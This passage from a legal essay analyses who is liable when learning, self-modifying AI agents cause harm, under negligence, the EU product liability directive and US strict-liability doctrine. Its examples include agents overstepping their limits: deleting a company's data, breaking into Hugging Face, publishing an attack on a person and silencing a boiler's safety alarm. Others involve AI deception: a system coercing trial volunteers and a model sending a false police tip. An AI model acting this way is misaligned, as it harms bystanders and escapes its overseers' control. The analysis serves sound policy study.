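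A business has to be more careful, because an employee's feedback can change how the agent treats everyone else. The employer with the hiring agent should assume that the agent will learn from managers' choices about whom to interview, and check those choices for bias. It could also let any manager correct a single ranking but require a supervisor's approval before a correction becomes a lasting rule.

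Users also need to correct the source of an agent's bad behavior. MJ Rathbun's user told it to be more professional but left the line "Don't stand down" in the file it read at the start of every session. Deleting that line would probably have helped more.

### How much users can realistically do

The main objection to putting these duties on users is that people are bad at watching machines. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the work of a radar operator by having volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began missing more of them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out a similar problem in industry, where engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch for the machine's rare failures, which people do especially badly. The operators also get less practice at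 the job they may suddenly have to take over.

Agents that ask for approval have the same problem. Suppose an agent requests approval for 40 actions a day, and one request in 500 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about every 12 days, after approving nearly 500 harmless ones. Checking each request properly for 30 seconds would take 20 minutes a day, and few people would keep that up. If the agent asked only about the two actions a day that could not be undone, the checks would take one minute. Watching without approving is even less useful when the agent is fast. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too short for anyone there to notice and stop it.

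Designers also tend to know much more than users, because they have seen the agent fail in tests and can compare reports from many customers. The law professor Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She adds that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That seems right, because the deployer may know things that the designer doesn't, such as that the new building has a forty-year-old boiler or that a password with broad access is stored in the next folder.

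The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that operators with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, operators can protect the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying in such conditions.

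A later accident both supports her argument and shows its limits. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators identified this distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, because the job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job and had reason to know that a person sitting alone in a car that nearly always drives itself will sometimes stop paying attention.

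These objections are strong against a duty of constant vigilance but much weaker against duties a user can fulfil once, or at a chosen time, such as withholding a password, making a separate backup or reading a short file on Sunday evening. A spending limit works equally well whether the user is tired or alert. Courts should therefore be more willing to blame users for giving an agent dangerous access than for missing one bad action among hundreds. Designers should not be able to avoid responsibility by adding an "approve" button.

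A German court rejected a similar attempt to rely on users in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own and "above all an expression of Google's business activities". He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of the summaries. Users who checked every answer would lose most of the benefit of a summary, and those who checked only the suspicious ones would miss plausible errors.

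Checking by readers also does little for the person a false answer describes. Google's summary wrongly identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. Even if most readers had checked and found the mistake, those who did not could have damaged his reputation. The German ruling concerns a company's own published answers, and Schneier writes "if the German ruling holds", which suggests it may not be final. The ruling also does not excuse a user who acts on an unchecked answer when the stakes are high. A landlord who read in a search summary that his boiler's pressure alarm was unnecessary would still have to check before disconnecting it.

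## When a product that keeps learning counts as defective

If the heating company and the landlord both took reasonable care, the scalded tenant has no negligence claim against either of them. The tenant may still have a claim under product liability, a form of strict liability that requires proof that the agent was defective but not that anyone was careless.

Courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer. Under the EU's directive of 1985, a manufacturer escaped liability if the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. This rule is fair to a carmaker whose customer later ruins the brakes, but it works badly for a learning agent. Suppose the company sells its heating agent to a German landlord in March 2027, and the agent passes every test that day. In June the agent writes the skill that silences the pressure alarm, and in August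 the boiler bursts. The company can truthfully say that the agent it sold contained no such skill.

The tenant could reply that the agent was already defective in March, because the company sold it with the ability to write itself a rule like that. Or the tenant could argue that the company should answer for the agent's condition in June, because it still controlled the agent then. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law, supports both arguments. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which would have left products marketed on that day under neither law. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

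### Who counts as the manufacturer of an agent

Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now lists it as one. The directive's recitals are not binding, but they help courts interpret the articles. According to them, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer.

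Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An agent that switches off an alarm is clearly different from a newspaper, but the law is less clear about an agent that only gives dangerous advice.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects, though the volunteers who wrote it are not. Software supplied at no charge can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange for it.

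Januschewsky (2026) says in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses, that merely using AI internally does not make a business a manufacturer. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. But Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and a first commercial use counts as putting the product into service. A landlord who builds his own heating agent and runs it in flats he rents out could therefore be its manufacturer.

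### The ability to learn as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The standard is the safety that the public at large may expect, so a tenant who has never heard of the agent has the same protection as the landlord who bought it.

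The recital on learning goes further, stating that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Read literally, this would make the company pay for any harm from something its agent had learned, even the bee stings that followed the agent's decision to run the pumps in short bursts at night.

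A narrower reading is more convincing. Articles 7 and 10 still require a defect, and a recital cannot override an article. The recital therefore seems to mean that a manufacturer cannot excuse a defective product by saying that it did not expect the product's behaviour. The public may expect a heating agent never to silence a safety alarm, but would not really expect it never to disturb bees. On this reading the tenant wins and the person stung probably loses. These are the same results as in negligence, but they no longer depend on whether the company took care.

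Warning landlords that the agent "may change its behaviour over time" would do little to make it safe and would not protect the company from liability. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration.

A court can treat a product that calls for especially high safety, such as a life-sustaining medical device, as defective because another unit in the same series was proven defective. If agents learn separately, a dangerous skill in one building's agent doesn't prove that the next building's agent has it, but every agent in the series has the ability to write such a skill. A claimant relying on the series would therefore do better to argue that this ability is the defect.

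### Defects that appear after release

Article 11 keeps the old defence that the defect arose later, but a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and the recitals list machine-learning algorithms among the things that can make a manufacturer liable for a later defect. If the heating company can update the agent over the internet, it cannot defend itself by pointing out that the agent wrote the skill in June.

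A manufacturer does not consent to an outside component merely by making it possible to add one. If the landlord had downloaded the alarm skill from a stranger's website, the company could argue that it never controlled that skill, though the tenant could still argue that a safe agent would have refused to run it. The company is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a company that could have repaired a dangerous agent and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm.

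Suppose instead that a company sells a robot that learns entirely offline and that nobody can update. The company loses control of the robot when it is sold, so it can argue that any harmful behavior developed after the sale. The injured person then has to argue that the robot was defective from the start because it could learn such behavior. This argument should often succeed if the company set no limits on what the robot could learn.

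A substantial modification can also restart the period for bringing claims, which normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. According to the recitals, if an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it, the modified product counts as reaching the market when the change happens. An agent that substantially modifies itself in its ninth year could therefore expose its manufacturer to claims for another ten years. An agent sold in 2025 might even come under the new directive if it changed substantially in 2027, although the articles do not say so directly.

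### Proving what the agent had learned

The tenant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Article 9 helps the tenant get evidence. Once the tenant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. That evidence could include the skill, the agent's version history and the feedback that led to the change. The court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form and can protect trade secrets.

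This is a large change in countries where a party usually does not have to give evidence to its opponent. The German chambers of industry and commerce objected in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that disclosure contradicts basic principles of civil procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation. A careful manufacturer of a learning agent would keep much of that documentation anyway.

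Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence it had to disclose.
2. The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. That includes lacking a log that the law requires.
3. The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

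If the agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For example, burns are typical damage when a boiler's pressure alarm has been silenced. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the alarm's sensor had already failed.

A further presumption covers cases too complex to prove. If the tenant faces "excessive difficulties" despite disclosure, they only have to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and do not have to explain how the AI works. Suppose experts put the chance that a learned rule silenced the alarm at 65%. An Irish court, which asks what is more likely than not, might accept that without the presumption. German judges normally want to be practically certain, so the presumption could decide the case in Germany.

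Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that kept no version history cannot be made to disclose one. Unless the law required a log, the tenant would have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases. Courts could count the missing history as one of the difficulties, since otherwise a manufacturer might gain by letting its agent overwrite the evidence.

### What science could have revealed

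A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. This "development risk defence" depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew. Article 11 considers knowledge at the time of release or during the period in which the manufacturer kept control, while the recital explaining it mentions only the period of control. A company that can still update its agent in 2029 should therefore expect to have to explain why research published by then could not have revealed the defect.

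The defence depends heavily on how the defect is described. If the defect is a skill that the agent wrote in June, nobody could have discovered it in March. But the experiments by Shao and colleagues had already shown that agents can lose their safeguards as they learn, and anyone could have discovered that this agent was able to switch off the alarm.

An English case under the 1985 directive supports the same conclusion. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to show which bags. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, not a known risk that producers could not detect in a particular bag. By that reasoning, a company that knows its agents sometimes learn to disable safeguards cannot use the defence merely because it could not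 tell which agent would do so. Later English judges have taken a more flexible view of what counts as a defect, so a manufacturer might still win by arguing that its product was not defective.

### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how Article 6 and the recitals apply to losses that learning agents could cause.

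| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's burns | Yes | Personal injury, which also includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| A burnt laptop the tenant uses for work and leisure | Yes | The exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
| Files the tenant uses for work and leisure | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| Family photographs, with no backup | Yes | Private data |
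| The landlord's wrecked boiler | No | Used exclusively for business |
| The 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos | No | Purely financial loss |
| A job lost to a biased hiring agent | No | Discrimination |
| Tenants' routines sent to strangers | No | Privacy, which data protection law covers |

Many of the best-known accidents with agents therefore fall outside the directive. PocketOS lost business data, and Scott Shambaugh suffered reputational harm. These victims would have to use contract, negligence, defamation or another branch of law. But the directive is generous within its scope. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, and the recitals rule out national caps on what a manufacturer must pay.

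In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining claims. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law without creating a new duty of care. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They could also have presumed that a proven fault caused the AI's output if this was reasonably likely, but the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

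The withdrawal matters most for claims against deployers. The tenant can use the new presumptions against the heating company but not against a landlord who ignored the agent's skills for months, because he is not the manufacturer. The proposal would also have helped companies and victims of discrimination in ways the product directive does not. It would have done less against hobbyists, because its presumption of causation would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the AI operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

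### Where the directive is law

By September 2026 only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had written the directive into national law, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who follow its progress. Another twelve countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria still had only a ministry draft. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it has left the EU.

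Claimants face a problem when a country is late in putting the directive into national law, because a directive does not directly bind private companies. If a boiler burst in Spain in January 2027 and Spain had not yet passed its law, a Spanish court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not apply the directive itself to the heating company.

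The national laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to use. The directive expressly allows countries to depart from the defence but not to change the threshold for the presumption, so companies may challenge the wording change. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effects to become clear only with the first court decisions.

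### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

American product liability is mostly state law, and no general statute settles whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* counts tangible goods as products, along with other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have been reluctant to include ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that its contents were not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants were safe to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

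In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida took a different approach. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the death by suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had used it for months. In May 2025 the judge let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which matters to developers whose models other companies build into agents.

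A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app's design was defective. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, and no jury decided the question.

By contrast, a case against Tesla did reach a jury. In August 2025 jurors in Miami found the company liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Because the software was part of a car, the claimants did not have to overcome the objection that software is not a product. People harmed by an agent that controls a boiler or a robot could probably avoid that objection for the same reason.

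For an agent that exists only as software, the line drawn in *Garcia* is useful but hard to apply. The heating agent's skill is a text file, but the tenant's complaint is about what the agent did with it, which looks like a product defect. A complaint about the blog post attacking Shambaugh would be closer to a complaint about expression, unless it concerned the agent's ability to publish without approval. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, challenged a form of learning more directly when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They list ChatGPT's persistent memory among the design features that they allege made the product dangerous.

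### The American tests for a defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect affects every unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings or instructions.

Courts are more likely to treat a harmful learned rule as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect. An agent that learns to silence alarms does so through a process that worked as the company designed it, and any copy in the same building might have learned the same rule. A claimant might still argue that the rule is a manufacturing defect because the company never intended it, since the claimant would then not have to propose a better design.

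The *Restatement* requires the product to have been defective at the time of sale, so the claimant must argue, as in Europe, that the dangerous ability was present from the start. Under an older and still influential rule, the product must also reach the user without substantial change. A manufacturer that designed the product to change could hardly rely on that rule.

The two main tests for a design defect are these:

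- *Risk against utility.* Under the *Restatement*, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. This is close to Learned Hand's comparison in *Carroll Towing*, with the product's lost benefits counted as part of the cost.
- *Consumer expectations.* A product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court preferred this test in 2015 and held that claimants need not prove an alternative design. California lets claimants use either test, but reserves consumer expectations for cases that ordinary experience can decide.

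The second test would suit a case where a heating system interferes with the alarm, because ordinary people expect it to leave the alarm alone, even though they know nothing about how an agent rewrites its skills. It would not suit a subtle error in a trading agent, because most people have no idea how safe such an agent ought to be. The test is also worrying for new technology, because if people get used to agents that behave erratically, they will expect less and the law will protect them less. The European test avoids some of this problem because it depends on what people are *entitled* to expect.

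A failure-to-warn claim requires a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced. The heating company could have told landlords to check for new skills whenever a recurring alarm stopped. But a tenant may never see the warning, and under the *Restatement* a warning does not excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger.

### Learning switched off, or learning within limits

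To win under the risk-utility test, the tenant could propose an agent that doesn't learn, or one that learns but cannot alter the alarm. Both are technically feasible, but whether either is a *reasonable* alternative depends on how much the learning is worth. The figures below are hypothetical and cover one building over a year.

| Design | Fuel saved by learning | Cost of limits | Expected injury costs | Net benefit |
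|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited learning | $100 | $0 | $30 | $70 |
| Learning switched off | $0 | $0 | $5 | −$5 |
| Learning, with the alarm locked | $95 | $2 | $6 | $87 |

Switching learning off would prevent $25 of expected injuries but give up $100 of fuel savings, so it is not a reasonable alternative. Locking the alarm is reasonable because it would prevent $24 of expected injuries and cost $7, including the small loss of fuel savings. The agent is therefore defective because it could learn to silence an alarm, rather than because it could learn at all. If learning saved only $10 of fuel a year, switching it off would also be a reasonable alternative.

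"Learning within limits" is too vague to count as a design, so the claimant has to name a specific limit and show that it would have prevented this accident. A lock on the alarm clearly would have. Retesting every new skill is harder to defend, because the test might have missed this one. The limit also has to be effective in practice. A written instruction did little to restore the safeguards of Shao and colleagues' coding agent, so a manufacturer could fairly argue that an instruction is a weak alternative design. A claimant could make the same argument against a manufacturer that relied on an instruction as its safeguard.

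Freezing the model is a better alternative if nobody can build reliable limits. An engineer can lock an alarm outside the agent's control, but has no comparable way to keep one habit from changing in a model that keeps updating its own weights. If such a model controls something dangerous, and its learning mainly makes its conversation more pleasant, a frozen version would be much safer and nearly as useful.

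Manufacturers may respond by letting the buyer choose whether the product keeps learning. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing bus injured a driver in the yard of a bus company that had declined an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving the alarm optional, because the buyer knew the product and the option well, the bus was reasonably safe without the alarm in some normal uses, and the buyer could judge the risk in its own yard. A hospital with its own engineers might be in a similar position when it decides whether to let an agent learn. A landlord with six flats usually is not, so an "adaptive mode" that is on by default should not shift responsibility to him.

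## Liability without fault

Even if the delivery company takes every reasonable precaution, its 1,000 robots will injure about two people a year. If the robots' design is also reasonable, an injured American pedestrian will probably lose under both negligence and product liability. Negligence law leaves the cost of these injuries with the pedestrians, strict liability moves it to the company, and a compensation fund would spread it over everyone who pays in.

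The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people deserve compensation when someone exposes them to a much greater risk than they impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a pedestrian poses no comparable danger to a delivery company. This is a good reason to compensate the pedestrian, but a weaker reason to compensate a landlord who installed a learning agent to save fuel, because he accepted the risk in exchange for a benefit.

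### Animals, employees, children and explosives

Courts already impose liability without fault in a few situations, and lawyers often propose extending one of them to AI agents.

The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the dangers typical of its species, however tame the individual. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a well-behaved circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside, and the circus had to pay damages. The keeper of a domestic animal is usually strictly liable only with some knowledge of the danger, but English courts interpret this requirement broadly. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses escaped from their field at night and collided with a car. Their keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them strictly liable because horses are known to bolt when terrified.

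Like animals, learning agents act without orders and pick up habits that nobody taught them. The elephant rule also disregards a good record, which is sensible for an agent that earned its record under rules it no longer runs on. And an agent that behaves well until a sensor fails resembles a horse that is docile until it panics. But an animal's species is fixed, whereas a heating agent could be harmless in March and write itself a dangerous skill by June. Applied strictly, the analogy would also put the whole cost on the landlord, because the animal rules make the keeper pay and not the breeder. That is reasonable for dogs, because a breeder cannot alter a dog after selling it, but the designer of an agent often can alter the agent after sale.

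Under *vicarious liability*, or *respondeat superior*, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. An agent resembles an employee because it works towards someone else's ends, uses some judgement and learns on the job. Courts also have long experience of employees who do things nobody told them to do. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship flooded a drydock by turning wheels on its wall. The government had to pay, because misbehaviour by sailors going to and from a ship is a risk of running one. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data out of spite against the company. An agent that silences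 an alarm to stop complaints is still trying to do its job, so the landlord would have difficulty relying on *Morrison*.

The main difficulty is that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, points out that something with no legal duties cannot commit a legal wrong. LawAI sees this as a reason to give agents duties of their own. Courts could instead pretend that the agent is a person and ask whether a person who did the same would have committed a wrong, but LawAI worries that this would obscure important differences between people and AI systems. For example, if a self-modifying robot raises its own speed limit by 1% every week, no single change looks like a wrong that a person could commit.

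Vicarious liability also wouldn't help the two pedestrians in the delivery company example if the robots drove as well as a careful person. The pedestrians wouldn't have to show that the employer was at fault, but they would still have to show that someone had done wrong.

Children learn from their surroundings in ways that nobody planned, while someone more capable supervises them. In England and most of the United States, parents are generally liable only for their own carelessness, as when a father let his son have a shotgun. Most American states also make parents pay for some damage their children cause deliberately, often up to a cap. France is much stricter. Since a 1997 case about a boy whose bicycle collided with a motorcycle, French parents have been liable for harm caused by a child who lives with them, even if they raised and supervised the child well.

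The French rule would compensate more victims, but the analogy between parents and designers is poor. Parents do not choose a child's dispositions the way a designer chooses a reward function. Their responsibility also ends as the child grows up and becomes liable in their place. An agent never becomes liable, so if the designer's responsibility decreased as the agent learned, nobody might be liable for the agents that had changed the most.

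The closest analogy is with liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not a common activity.

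This test addresses the danger that remains after everyone has been careful, but few agents would meet it. A 0.2% yearly chance of an injury is probably not "highly significant", and agents that book travel or sort email are already common. Cars also injure people despite careful driving, and courts do not treat driving as abnormally dangerous. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that shipped it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. By that reasoning, negligence law should still govern a heating agent if its designer can simply lock the alarm. An agent that keeps changing its own weights while it controls a gas supply is a much better candidate for strict liability, if nobody has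 a reliable way to keep its safeguards intact.

Legislators could also apply the rule by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies, and that those companies use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model. Both problems are real, but a scalded tenant faces them just as much, so they do not explain why the bill covers only catastrophes. Disclosure rules like those in Europe's product liability directive would partly solve the first problem without strict liability.

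### How carefully, and how much

The economist Steven Shavell gave a different kind of argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980):

1. The number of accidents depends on how carefully people do something and on how much of it they do.
2. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the injuries that remain, so it can ignore them when it decides how many robots to run.
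3. A court could in theory call it careless to run so many robots, but it would need to know what each robot was worth, and courts rarely attempt this.
4. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury, so it has a reason to run a robot only if the robot earns more than its injuries cost.

Each of the company's robots has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a $200,000 injury, for an expected loss of $400 a year. Suppose 700 robots work on busy routes and earn $1,000 each per year after the cost of precautions, while 300 work on quiet routes and earn $250 each. Under negligence, the company runs all of them. The 300 robots on quiet routes earn $75,000 and cause $120,000 in expected injuries, a net loss to society of $45,000. Under strict liability, the company would withdraw those 300.

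How often a learning agent changes its rules is part of its level of activity, since each change is another chance to adopt a bad rule. In a negligence case, the tenant would have to show, perhaps without any figures, that the company let the agent change its rules unreasonably often. A strictly liable company would have to work out for itself how often the agent should change its rules, and it has the data to do so. It would also have a reason to pay for precautions that no court would think to demand, such as research into why safeguards weaken during retraining. These incentives seem the best argument for making designers strictly liable, because designers know so much more than anyone who might sue them.

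However, strict liability can also discourage useful activity. Suppose each quiet-route robot saves its customers $200 a year that the company cannot charge for. Each robot then produces $450 in benefits and causes $400 in injuries, so withdrawing all 300 would make society $15,000 worse off. The same could be true of a medical agent whose discoveries mostly benefit its competitors' patients. A negligence rule lets the company keep such robots running, but it leaves injured pedestrians to bear the costs of a service that benefits others. Keeping strict liability and subsidizing the activity would be fairer to them, though a government would have to know which activities deserved a subsidy.

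Users might also become less careful if the designer always paid. A landlord who knows that the heating company will compensate any injured tenant may stop reading the agent's skills. The law can reduce this problem by keeping the landlord liable for his own negligence alongside the company's strict liability. It could also reduce an injured user's compensation if the user's carelessness contributed to the accident. These rules do not affect how much a careful landlord uses the agent, but the company could do so by charging him for each building, and more for those with older boilers.

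### Paying for catastrophes that have not happened

Ordinary strict liability gives companies too little reason to avoid the worst accidents, because no company could pay for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed treating the training and deployment of the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. When one of these systems causes a smaller accident that nearly became much worse, courts would also award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, even if nobody acted maliciously.

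In a hypothetical example, releasing a model carries one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so it counts the risk as $1 million, a hundredth of its true size. Now suppose the same fault has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident for which the company can pay. If $p_c$ and $L_c$ are the probability and cost of the catastrophe, and $p_s$ is the probability of the smaller accident, the punitive damages $D$ should be

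$$D = \frac{p_c L_c}{p_s} = \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.01} = \$10\text{ billion}.$$

The company now expects to pay $100 million on average, so it has a reason to spend up to that much to remove the fault.

Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It fails to recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. The company can compensate them. But the incident shows that the system was willing to harm people to reach its goal, and a more patient system might have waited until it could harm more people.

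Self-modification affects what a court can infer from such an accident. If the willingness to deceive came from the model's original training, every copy probably shares it, and large punitive damages may be justified. But if one hospital's agent learned it from months of careless feedback, the accident is much weaker evidence about other copies. A court could distinguish these cases only if someone had kept the agent's earlier versions.

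The proposal also faces serious legal and practical obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the clinical trial did $1 million of harm, $10 billion would be 10,000 times that. Courts may consider harm that nearly happened, but they probably would not go this far. Nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 or one in 100 million, yet the first figure makes the damages a thousand times larger.

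Punishing near-misses would also give companies a reason to hide them. The developer is often the first to know, as Anthropic was when its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Weil's proposal would therefore need a strictly enforced duty to report accidents, and perhaps lower damages for companies that reported early. Weil (2026) still argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law needs to change before AI companies will answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

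### The American debate in autumn 2026

The Trump administration has mostly preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so, and that few precedents establish who pays for harm done by agents or how careful developers have to be.

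Relying on lawsuits works only if existing law gives victims a good claim. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under it when the hacker is an autonomous agent, and the answer is unclear. Weil warned in Bloomberg remarks quoted by Stanciuc that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being legally liable. Weil's warning is more convincing about criminal liability than about compensation, because a careless company might still owe damages in negligence, though victims could struggle to recover purely financial losses.

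Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

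The next day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) also quotes him as saying that makers should be responsible if they make a product "in a reckless kind of way", and recklessness is a more serious fault than carelessness. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly emphasised competition with China, while its senior Democrat, Andy Kim, doubted that voluntary commitments from companies would be enough.

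Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support some civil claims, but he wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He recommended strict liability for serious injuries or deaths connected with such an attack. This would help a patient whose ventilator failed when an agent attacked a hospital, but not the tenant with the burst boiler.

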